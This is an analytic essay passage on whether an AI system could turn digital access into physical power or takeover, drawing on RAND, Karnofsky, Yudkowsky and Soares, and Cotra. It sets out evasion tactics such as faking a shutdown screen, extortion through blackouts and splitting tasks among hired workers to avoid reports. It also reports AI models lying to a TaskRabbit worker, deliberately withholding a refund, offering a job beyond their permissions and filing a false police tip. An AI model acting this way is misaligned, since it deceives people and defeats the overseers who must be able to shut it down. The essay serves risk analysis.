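Chin and colleagues observe that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. A blackout therefore need not amount to loss of control over AI. A region that loses its grid for a day has lost control of its electricity supply, but its government can still send engineers, bring in generators and order the AI system's developer to shut the system down. Disruption is most useful to an AI system as a means to something else, such as occupying the people who would otherwise be looking for its copies, and it would work best if it lasted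 longer than the search.

### Leverage over people

An AI system could threaten to cause a blackout unless people left it running. It would have to prove that it had access, which would show the operators where to look. They could then disconnect the controllers or switch to manual operation. The threat would be stronger if the AI system had access to many plants and revealed its access to only one.

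An AI system attempting extortion might not need to reach the industrial controls. In May 2021, criminals encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. It also shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and the five-day shutdown caused a fuel shortage. This suggests that extortionists often don't need control of the physical equipment.

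An AI system can also gain leverage without making a threat. If a city depends on the system to balance its grid and no longer has staff who can do the job, switching the system off would cause a blackout. People would hesitate to switch it off even if the system had never mentioned that possibility. This leverage grows the longer the system works well. It comes from granted access, so an intruder would find it much harder to acquire.

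### Power for the AI system's own computers

An AI system runs on computers that need electricity and cooling. This limits what it could gain from attacking a grid, because the blackout would also reach its own data centre. Backup generators might keep the building running for a day or two, after which somebody would have to deliver more fuel. An AI system trying to survive would have more reason to protect its power supply than to attack the grid.

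Data centres are also starting to help manage electricity grids. Utility Dive reports a trial in Arizona that cut a data centre's energy use by 25% for three hours, to show that AI data centres could relieve the grid when demand is high. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, slightly more than Japan's total use. An AI system that managed a data centre's power use could ignore a request to reduce it, though the grid company could still disconnect the site.

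An AI system would gain more from controlling the building that houses its own computers than from controlling a distant power station. If a company let its model manage the cooling and electrical systems of the data centre in which it runs, the model could respond to a remote shutdown attempt by keeping the power on and showing staff a screen on which the machines appear to be off. A system that started without this access would have to break into the building's controls before the shutdown. The intruders in Ukraine took months to prepare an attack of that sort. An AI intruder might need much less time, but probably at least a few minutes.

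Access to the building's controls may therefore be a distinct pathway if the model has no copies elsewhere. It is also one of the easiest to close, because a technician can cut power to the computers by opening a mechanical circuit breaker that has no network connection, regardless of what the screen shows.

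## Ordering goods and hiring people

A model with no access to a laboratory, robot or power plant may still have an account at an online shop. If it also has money, it can have goods delivered or pay somebody to do a job. Purchasing therefore lets the model act in the physical world through warehouse staff, couriers and hired workers. It is also the most ordinary way to get other kinds of physical access, because laboratory time, robots and pumps can all be bought or rented.

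### From an order to a working pump

Suppose a model wants to replace the pump in the cooling loop of the computer room.

| Step | What the model can do | Where it needs a person or an address |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a supplier | Search, compare prices and ask for quotes | Usually nowhere |
| Identity checks | Fill in the forms | The account has to belong to a real person or company |
| Payment | Enter the details, if it has them | Somebody opened the bank account and may have to approve large payments |
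| Shipping | Choose a delivery date and track the parcel | The courier needs an address |
| Receipt | Send a message that the parcel is coming | Somebody has to take it indoors |
| Assembly | Write instructions and check photographs | A technician has to fit the pump |

The model can do the first three steps from a browser if somebody has already set up the accounts. Money doesn't remove the last two steps, because somebody still has to pick up a delivered pump before it can cool anything.

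An ordinary shop checks little more than whether the payment works. Banks and payment companies verify who owns an account and look for transactions that don't fit its history. Sellers of hazardous materials usually want to know more, such as which institution the customer works for and what the material is for, and they may deliver only to that institution. (Cloud laboratories can screen customers and experiments in a similar way.)

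These checks mostly concern the customer, so they are a much greater obstacle to a model that starts with nothing than to one that already manages a company's purchasing. The first would have to pose as a customer or recruit one, while the second orders through an account that suppliers know, and its requests look like the company's. A supplier might still phone about a strange item, and the company's accountants can read the invoice, but the account gives the model credibility that it could not get with money alone.

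### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, have tested how well models buy and sell real goods. In the first phase of Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack.

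Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When an employee asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It also refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. But it lost money. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. For a time, it told customers to send money to a payment account that it had made up. It also promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

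In this test, Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler and the model's email tool could not send real emails, so no outside company had to decide whether to accept an AI system as a customer. Andon Labs' employees also restocked the shop.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which newer Claude models ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, use a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to follow a procedure for checking prices and delivery times before quoting them.

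A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was added, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds.

Claudius still had no access to a payment interface, to make sure it checked with a person before buying anything. People also had to stop some of its plans. It was ready to agree to a fixed price for a large delivery of onions in January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. Claudius also had no permission to employ anyone, and it backed down when another employee objected.

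The guard offer is a small example of an agent seeking human help outside its permissions. Claudius made the offer to protect the shop, which was its job, so the offer is not evidence of a hidden aim. But an agent that can send messages can make such an offer even if hiring is not listed among its affordances.

Simulations allow longer tests without real stock. Vending-Bench 2, from Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year, with suppliers that may overcharge or deliver late. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for the previous best model, Gemini 3 Pro. Opus 4.6 also promised a customer a refund and deliberately never sent it. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, which may explain the lie. Newer models can probably earn more, but the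 simulation doesn't test whether a real supplier would open an account for them.

### Shops with human staff

On 10 April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices* identifies the underlying model as Claude Sonnet 4.6. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna had a budget of $100,000. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired staff. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Luna also managed the stock, prices and suppliers, while its employees greeted customers and restocked the shelves.

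Luna made mistakes with the staff's schedules and ordered far too many toilet seat covers. It expected to make a profit within three months, which the founders of Andon Labs thought unlikely.

Andon Labs then opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2026), *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode in it. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

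Mona misjudged a physical process and needed people to correct it, as Claude did with the foaming protein solution. Besides carrying things, the baristas supplied knowledge of the kitchen that the agent lacked.

A human company, Andon Labs, made these businesses possible. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs describes them as having no human decision-makers, which is true of much of the daily work. But Blooloop's *Andon Market* notes that the company signed the three-year lease before handing the premises to Luna, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company built in protections for the workers. The shops show that a model can recruit and direct staff when a company supplies the premises, the money and its legal identity. A model that had escaped its developers would have to obtain all three some other way.

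### Hiring people one task at a time

An agent may need someone for only ten minutes, rather than as a standing affordance like a shop assistant. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets software agents search for workers, post tasks and pay for them. People can also post tasks. According to heise online's *Rent a human*, workers must prove that they did the job, for example with photographs.

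The number of registered workers is a poor measure of how much work the site arranges. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives the platform's own count of more than 776,000 workers. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February, about two weeks after the launch. Of these, 99 came through channels meant for software. People can use the same channels, so this does not prove that AI systems wrote the tasks, but some accounts posted tasks within seconds of one another.

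| Status | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Open | 168 |
| Cancelled | 50 |
| Assigned | 39 |
| Marked completed | 37 |
| Partly filled | 9 |

Even the 37 completed tasks are doubtful, because 35 of them had no worker recorded as hired. The paper also states that 97.4% of the tasks were at least partly filled, which can't be right when more than half were still open. The figure seems to come from confusing tasks with places for workers. The tasks offered 12,049 places, of which 0.8% were filled, according to the paper's own breakdown by channel.

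Some work may have happened without appearing in these records. One of the researchers applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. The requester never accepted the application or paid, but had already gained the follower.

The median task drew 29 applications, so there was no shortage of willing workers. Most tasks didn't require anyone to go to a particular place, but some did. An account called Clawdia, using a channel for AI agents, wanted someone to deliver an item to a named place in Barcelona at an exact time. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot body, writing "I need a body". Mehta and Deshkumar do not establish that anyone completed either task.

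RentAHuman has since described larger projects on its profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator, including data collection for robotics companies and a laundromat managed by AI. The profile gives no count of completed jobs, so the site's usefulness to an agent working alone remains uncertain.

### An event in a park

Agents can also get people to attend an event without paying them. In AI Village, a public experiment, several language model agents share a goal. In June 2025, their goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. Twenty-three people came to a park in San Francisco to hear it.

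The agents had publicity that an unknown system would lack, because people could watch the project online and send them suggestions. A human volunteer hosted the event. Many of the guests presumably came because AI had organised it, so the turnout is weak evidence about whether people would come for a purpose they found dull or suspicious. Still, the agents used messages to bring people together at a chosen time and place, which most robots could not have done for them.

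### A false tip to the police

A model can also accidentally prompt people to act. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

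In the tip, the sender claimed to have seen someone matching "the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page described no suspect. The model left the optional contact fields blank. Anthropic interprets the record as showing that Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

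A spam filter stopped the tip before it reached the police department's Real-Time Crime Center. FOX 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* reports that even without the filter, a person would have had to review it. If the tip had passed both checks, detectives might have searched for a witness who did not exist. The police did not explain why the filter caught the tip, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would also catch one with a name and a phone number.

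Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, then stopped the testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. It told the police on 7 October. Anthropic had permitted the browsing and kept the records, but with any granted access, records help only if somebody reads them in time to act.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several other cases, including one in which a model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load. It concludes that the cases found so far had minimal effects in the world. PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police*, by a law professor, warns that small errors add up. As an illustration, if agents did a million tasks a day and one in 10,000 went wrong, there would be 100 errors daily. A filter at the receiving institution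 is therefore useful even when each agent is fairly reliable.

### Hired people compared with robots

For a system that needs hands, people are usually the better choice today.

| | Hired people | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Can cope with unfamiliar rooms and objects | Good at repeated jobs, unreliable at new ones |
| Cost | Low for a short task, higher for skilled work | High at first, then low for each extra task |
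| Speed | Minutes to days to recruit | Immediate if already in place |
| Secrecy | Can remember and report what they did | May keep logs that the owner or maker can read |
| Refusal | Can question the task or walk away | Depends on the robot's safeguards |

The median pay on RentAHuman was $25 per worker. The home robot NEO cost $20,000 when 1X began taking orders in October 2025, enough to pay 800 workers at that rate. A robot becomes cheaper than hiring people if it works every day for years, but carrying one parcel upstairs would hardly justify buying one.

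People's greatest advantage as a safeguard is that they can refuse, but this is easy to overestimate. In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model, with some help from researchers, asked a worker on the job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker helped. On RentAHuman, a request to create email accounts in bulk, which Mehta and Deshkumar class as fraud, drew 87 applications. The applications don't show that anyone completed the job, but evidently many people did not find the request too suspicious to apply.

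A robot could still matter, mainly because recruiting people takes time. In the ten minutes before a technician reaches the server room, a model could not recruit a stranger, explain the job and get that person through the door. But it might ask an employee who already works there and is used to its instructions. Staff like Luna's can therefore be part of a starting position, just as a robot can. When a plan takes weeks, a system has time to hire the people it lacked at the start, so having workers from the beginning saves it time at most. The section "The case that digital access is enough, and the replies" covers whether recruited people would be enough for a takeover.

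### Dividing a task

A worker usually sees only the request. One person might receive a box, another take it to a workshop and a third photograph the finished machine, without any of them learning what the machine is for. Mehta and Deshkumar add that workers can't tell whether a human or an AI hired them, because RentAHuman labelled the employer as human on 300 of the 303 tasks, including every task posted through a software channel.

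Dividing the work adds witnesses, any of whom can talk to a friend, keep a photograph or recognise the machine on the news. Suppose two helpers each know enough to have a 30% chance of reporting the job. If they decide independently, the chance that neither reports it is 49%. If the system instead splits the job among 20 people who each have a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does rises to 67%, but at 5% each it falls to 36%. Splitting a task helps to hide it only if each helper's chance of reporting it falls enough to offset the larger number of helpers.

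Some jobs are also hard to split. The person who assembles a machine sees most of its parts and, if one doesn't fit, may have to ask what the machine is supposed to do.

A supplier or job site can see more than any single worker if the orders come from one account. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules, such as looking for requests to create accounts, on the 303 tasks. The rules flagged 52 tasks, 51 of which the researchers had judged abusive. This result probably overstates the rules' accuracy, because the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the same tasks. The rules also examine each task separately, so a harmful project made entirely of innocent errands would go unnoticed unless somebody compared the orders.

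## The case that digital access is enough, and the replies

A system with only an internet connection could hire a courier, break into a pump's controller or persuade an employee to unlock a door. If it could do enough of this, having its own laboratory or robots from the start would only save it time. Several prominent writers on AI risk hold roughly this view, while sceptics reply that turning ability into physical power is much harder than these examples suggest.

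### The argument from acquired access

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the argument briefly in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are thinking of a superintelligence, an AI that greatly outperforms people at virtually every kind of thinking. Their answer has five premises:

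- The AI can communicate with its users or reach the wider internet.
- It can get people to act for it by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them, much as some crime bosses ran their empires from prison.
- It can do anything online that a remote worker or a hacker could do.
- If it needs robots, it can take them over by hacking or by deceiving people. Yudkowsky and Soares think that software holds today's robots back more than hardware does, and a smart enough AI could write better software.
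- People may give it robots anyway. AI companies might put their models in charge of whole fleets, and the longer AI takes to become very capable, the more robots there will be.

The first premise is true of most models in use. The second is harder to judge, because the evidence for it mostly concerns small favours. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in 2025, many users demanded it back, although the model had not tried to organise them. Hundreds of people turned up for a Halloween parade that a language model had made up. But complaining to a company takes little effort, and the crowd expected to see a parade. Neither case shows that people would do months of skilled or illegal work for an AI.

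The crime bosses' helpers did commit serious crimes. But a boss in prison usually had money, a reputation and a loyal organisation before the arrest, so the comparison fits an AI system that had built a network before its developers confined it. It is less informative about a system that starts with nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligence might not need robots, because a couple of assistants with access to a biological laboratory could be enough. This depends on how far intelligence can replace experiments. GPT-5 needed six rounds of experiments, and help from Ginkgo's staff, to make one harmless protein more cheaply. A superintelligence would presumably need fewer rounds. If it needed only one or two, a couple of assistants might be enough, but if it needed hundreds, it would need a well-supplied laboratory for years. Nobody knows which case is more likely, because simulations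 can replace an experiment only where scientists already have the data to build them.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, does not rely on superintelligence. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that AI systems have roughly human abilities and cooperate to overthrow humanity. He then argues that they could succeed, in the literal sense that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. After those two assumptions, the argument runs as follows:

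1. There would be a great many AI systems, because training a model takes far more computing power than running it.
2. They could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same hardware.
3. They could obtain property and servers that people could not easily shut down. Human allies might rent these for them, or the systems might fake ordinary work on their owner's servers while using them for something else.
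4. From this protected base, they could recruit more allies, develop weapons and build factories and robots.
5. AI systems elsewhere would help them, including the ones that people were relying on to fight back.

The first step comes with numbers, which Karnofsky bases on a report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that training takes 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second:

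10^30 ÷ 10^14 per second = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing power that trained the model could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each, a number equal to roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. This number depends on the ratio of the computation used in training to the computation needed to run a copy. If training took 10^28 operations and running a copy took as much computation as before, the same calculation would give only 3 million copies.

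Even 300 million copies would have no hands, so the physical part of the argument is in the third and fourth steps. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. The thought experiment gives good reason to worry about such a group, but it doesn't show that they would win. AI systems would also have a weakness that these humans lack, because the computers they run on are on Earth, where somebody can unplug them. Karnofsky concedes that this would make a takeover harder, but thinks a large population of AIs would probably find some way around it.

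In the scenario Karnofsky considers most likely, people spread AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, and perhaps put it in control of large numbers of robots, drones and military aircraft. The AIs mostly behave well until they have a real chance of winning, as rebels often do before a revolution. Physical access matters a great deal in this scenario, but people grant it before the takeover begins.

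Karnofsky does describe a more digital version, set in a world that has deliberately built few advanced AIs. One system breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits a few people and starts earning money. From outside, this might look like a small group renting servers for financial trading. He thinks such a world could be even more dangerous, because the system would have little competition for all the unused computing power.

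Karnofsky's argument depends heavily on the assumption that the AIs cooperate with one another. He considers the objection that no single system could dominate because many companies and governments would have AI. He answers that this balance doesn't help if the AIs side with one another against people. That follows from his assumption, but if even some of the AIs did not cooperate with the others, people could use them to look for the hidden servers.

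### Waiting for people to hand over access

A system that can't acquire a laboratory or a fleet of robots might be able to wait until somebody gives it one. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) explains why people might do this even if they had doubts. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees far more intelligent than humans. The chimpanzees work in a closed laboratory for food and entertainment, but would seize power if that got them more of either. If they could design a vaccine during a pandemic, or win a war or an election for somebody, the pressure to use them would be enormous. People would gradually give them more influence outside the laboratory.

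A few reckless users would be enough. As more organisations become able to build powerful AI, it becomes more likely that at least one is overconfident or cares little about the risk. Carlsmith adds that competition doesn't always produce this result. Drug companies compete fiercely, but regulation, liability and market pressure have kept many of them from cutting corners on safety.

Waiting is also risky for the AI system. Its developers may retrain it or replace it with a newer model before it gets the access it is waiting for. Other systems may act too early and get caught. Carlsmith calls such cases warning shots, and gives the example of a laboratory that notices its AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. After enough warning shots, people might become more careful about what they connect to AI.

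Carlsmith cautions against relying on these warnings. A more capable system can better predict which attempts people will notice, so the warnings might become rarer even if the underlying problem remains. People might also train a system to avoid only the lies they can detect, rather than all lies.

If waiting is the AI system's best option, the people who decide whether to grant access have much influence over the outcome. They could refuse to connect a model to a weapons system or a laboratory, and the model would then have to rely on hacking and persuasion. This part of the argument therefore supports the prediction that systems will get physical access, but it does not show that the access is unimportant.

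### RAND's study of extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by RAND, an American research organisation, examines the most extreme outcome, human extinction. Michael Vermeer was the lead author, as he was of RAND's paper on hijacked robots. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that the team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would want to. They did not count a collapse of society that left some people alive.

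The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Humans are too numerous and too spread out for the world's roughly 12,000 warheads to reach them all. The fires would put less ash into the atmosphere than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the usable farmland. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, a news account of the study in The Sociable, lists three ways AI might still contribute to a nuclear war. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or an AI might gain unauthorised control over the weapons.

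The team was less sure about pathogens and could not rule out extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually repopulate the world. Many communities would also isolate themselves. The AI would then have to find and kill the survivors without the workers who had kept its power supply running. According to The Sociable, the report concluded that the AI would need either human help or generally capable robots for the physical work.

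The third scenario was geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. The team thought people could survive ordinary global warming, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report called this a true extinction threat that might disprove the hypothesis, although it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. An AI would have to organise chemical production on an enormous scale and hide its purpose from everyone involved.

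From these scenarios, the team derived four requirements. To cause extinction, an AI would need to:

- have extinction as an objective
- gain control of the key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means of launching weapons
- persuade or deceive people into helping, and avoid detection
- keep running without human maintainers.

Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. He also thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

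The RAND study is mostly compatible with what people like Yudkowsky and Soares say about access, although sceptics often cite it against them. It requires an AI to *gain* control of physical systems, but does not specify that the AI must have that control at the start. Persuading people is another of the study's four requirements, and is also a way to gain that control. The main disagreement is over how difficult this would be. Vermeer considers each scenario immensely challenging, while Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would have many ways to do it.

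The requirement to survive without maintainers is different, because persuasion cannot keep a power station running once the staff are dead. An AI would need enough machines to replace them, which "Whether an AI system could keep running without human labour" discusses.

Critics argue that researchers cannot predict what something much smarter than them would do, so examining three scenarios proves little. This is a fair limit on RAND's conclusion, since the study can't rule out a method its researchers did not think of. But the possibility of an unspecified method is not evidence that extinction would be easy, and without knowing the method, we can't tell whether the AI would need a laboratory at the start.

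### Whether taking control needs less force

A better reply from critics of the study is that an AI could take control without killing everyone. Conquerors usually win by showing enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless, and they seldom kill the whole population. An AI that gained control this way could later cause extinction by any means it chose, with no deadline. On this view, RAND's threshold is far too high for anyone worried about loss of control.

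The critics support this with the German bombing of Rotterdam on 14 May 1940. It killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Netherlands' population of about 9 million, and the country surrendered that day.

The death toll is about right, but it doesn't measure the military force behind the deaths. German troops had been fighting in the Netherlands for four days, and Germany was threatening to bomb Utrecht next. The Dutch commander surrendered to an army that could destroy more cities and then occupy them, and an AI system with only an internet connection would have no such army.

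Deaths are also a poor guide to whether a country will surrender. German bombing killed about 43,000 British civilians between September 1940 and May 1941, or roughly 0.09% of the population. That share is seven times the Rotterdam figure, and Britain kept fighting. The Soviet Union lost about one in seven of its people during the war and did not surrender either. An important difference is that Germany never occupied Britain or all of the Soviet Union.

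The Dutch defeat wasn't permanent. The queen and the government had escaped to London and continued the war from there, and Allied armies liberated the country by May 1945. Under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, the occupation might still count as loss of control, since regaining control was extremely costly. But the Dutch needed outside armies to regain it, and there would be no outside armies if an AI system had taken control everywhere.

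The critics are therefore right that control can require much less killing than extinction, and RAND's study doesn't show that a takeover is unlikely. But the critics' example doesn't support the case that digital access is enough, because it suggests that a small amount of violence works when the attacker visibly has the physical means to use much more. An AI would need a substitute for the German army, such as control of weapons or essential services, or a very large number of human supporters.

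### Whether ability becomes power

An AI can already get people to do errands, as the evidence on hiring shows, but a takeover would need supporters who kept helping after they understood what they were part of, or after the police questioned them. Governments can freeze bank accounts and arrest the people who rent the servers. If the AI relied on one human leader as its public face, that person could betray it or make demands. If it openly held territory, other countries could cut off its electricity and imports. Karnofsky replies that a base could be hard to identify because it would officially belong to people, and that it might later become strong enough that governments hesitated to attack it, as they do with many small countries. That is plausible once the base is strong, but it would be most vulnerable while it was still building its defences.

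The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more general reason for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power to change the world, and argue that humans owe their own power to tools rather than to raw intelligence. A very capable AI might therefore have little power if people limit the tools it can use. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend audits, monitoring, fail-safes and "least privilege", the computer security principle that each program should get only the access it needs for its job.

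If intelligence needs tools to become power, then it matters a great deal whether an AI starts with access to a laboratory or a fleet of robots. One reply is that people used their intelligence to get their tools in the first place. An AI might do the same, but early humans, unlike the AI, had no more powerful species watching them and deciding which tools they could have.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply this account to superintelligent AI, because they regard the usual concept of it as incoherent. So their argument is not a direct answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, who think such an AI is possible and base the rest of their case on that.

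Power also doesn't have to be physical. Chin and colleagues point out that governments and teachers can be firmly in control without physically intervening. People follow a government's orders partly because they accept its authority and partly because it has police. An AI would lack both at first, but it could gain some authority if an organisation gave it the right to make decisions. It could then direct a company that owns thousands of robots without having any of its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts such delegated authority among the things that shape a system's effective power.

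Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI, thinks that people will give this authority away. His paper "Control Inversion", summarised in Import AI (2025), argues that as AI becomes more capable and autonomous, it will absorb power from the people who use it instead of giving them more. The dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor is partly about human institutions, because least privilege works only if organisations keep applying it when a competitor that has given its AI more access is making more money.

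### Capability, time and the outcome

Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about how capable the AI is, how long it has and what it has to achieve.

| | Capability | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Far above human | No fixed limit | Extinction |
| Karnofsky | Roughly human, in huge numbers | Long enough to build a protected base | Everyone killed, enslaved or contained |
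| Vermeer | Enough to meet all four requirements | Long enough to reach the last survivors | Extinction |
| Critics of RAND | Well above human | No limit once the AI is in control | Takeover, perhaps followed by extinction |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Possibly high, but with limited power | Slow adoption | People stay in control |

A system that can reliably hack, earn money and deceive people has less need of a head start, but one that can't may never get a laboratory unless somebody gives it one. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, September 2026) reported that AI would still have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight, resisting shutdown and gaining access to real-world systems before it could cause loss of control. Recent incidents show that models will sometimes break into outside systems without permission. The agents seem to have been focused on the task at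 hand, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), so the incidents don't show that models would break in for a lasting aim of their own. They also don't show that models could turn such access into physical power.

A weak model may be unable to do anything dangerous with a laboratory, and a superintelligence might easily get one without being granted access. Granted access is probably most valuable to a system in between, which could use a laboratory well but would probably get caught trying to obtain one.

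Acquiring equipment takes time, and a longer effort is harder to hide. Suppose the people overseeing a system have a 5% chance of discovering its plan in each month it spends acquiring equipment. The plan would have about an 86% chance of staying hidden for three months, but only about a 16% chance of staying hidden for three years. A system that waits for people to grant it access avoids this risk, because it hasn't yet done anything wrong for them to discover.

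Whether digital access is enough can depend heavily on the outcome being considered. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), put human extinction 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control only 1 to 5 years away. He expected humans to lose control through economic competition or AI's psychological hold on people, neither of which requires the AI to start with a robot or a laboratory. These are one person's estimates.

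Bengio and colleagues use "passive loss of control" to describe people relying on AI so heavily that they can no longer direct it. This could happen entirely through office software, without intrusion or hired helpers. Extinction would require far more physical action, because the AI would need to reach every surviving community and then maintain its own hardware. Evidence that an AI could cause one of these outcomes with an internet connection is therefore weak evidence that it could cause the other.

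## Whether an AI system could keep running without human labour

An AI system that killed everyone would also kill the people who run power stations, repair data centres and make computer chips. To keep running, it would need machines ready to take over their work. RAND's requirement that such a system survive without human maintainers is therefore the strongest candidate for a distinct pathway.

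Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, calls an AI that meets this requirement self-sufficient. In a January 2026 post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems and supporting infrastructure that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The infrastructure includes the AIs' chips, the industries that make and power those chips, and robots that can build and maintain those industries.

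Under this definition, self-sufficiency depends on which machines exist as well as on what the AI can do. An AI might know how to run a power station through robots, but it isn't self-sufficient if people still do that work and nobody has built the robots. Cotra expects the gap between having the ability and being self-sufficient to be short, because AI companies and chip makers would automate their own work as soon as they could.

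### From a failed power supply to a quartz mine

If the power supply in one server fails, a technician takes a spare from a shelf and installs it within a few minutes. A robot might learn to do this, or the AI could leave that server off and use another.

After enough failures, the stock of spare parts runs out. A new power supply comes from a factory that buys circuit boards and copper wire from other factories. A new processor is much harder to make. Miners dig up high-purity quartz, other companies turn it into silicon wafers, and a chip factory etches circuits into the wafers with lithography machines from yet another company. AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term effects of AI, points out that each step has only a few key companies, in different parts of the world. Their engineers learn much of what they know through apprenticeship and experience.

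Mines depend on other supplies too, because their excavators need fuel, tyres and spare parts, and some of those parts contain chips. The whole supply chain also needs electricity. The IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) mentions a planned data centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would need 5 gigawatts and cover 10 square miles. Robots that maintained such a site would have to look after its power stations as well as its computers.

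### Lasting for months and lasting for decades

Keeping existing computers running is much easier than replacing them. The times below are rough guesses for an AI that has lost all its human workers.

| Task | What the AI would need | When it would fail without this |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the power on | Robots to supply fuel and repair lines, or its own solar panels and batteries | Days to weeks |
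| Repair servers | Robots that can swap parts, and a stock of spares | Months to years |
| Replace chips | Chip factories and everything that supplies them | Years to decades |
| Make many more copies | New mines, factories and power stations | No deadline |

AI Impacts gives the lifetime of a GPU, the chip that runs most large AI models, as about five to seven years. An AI could probably keep operating for longer by running its chips gently, salvaging others from abandoned buildings and making do with fewer copies of itself. Cotra adds that it could distil itself into smaller models, so that more copies fit on the same hardware.

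Suppose the AI had a million chips and a tenth of those still working failed each year. About 120,000 would still work after 20 years, which might be long enough to rebuild a simple chip industry. But the AI would need robots to do the rebuilding and, in the meantime, to maintain the power supply, which would otherwise fail within a few days.

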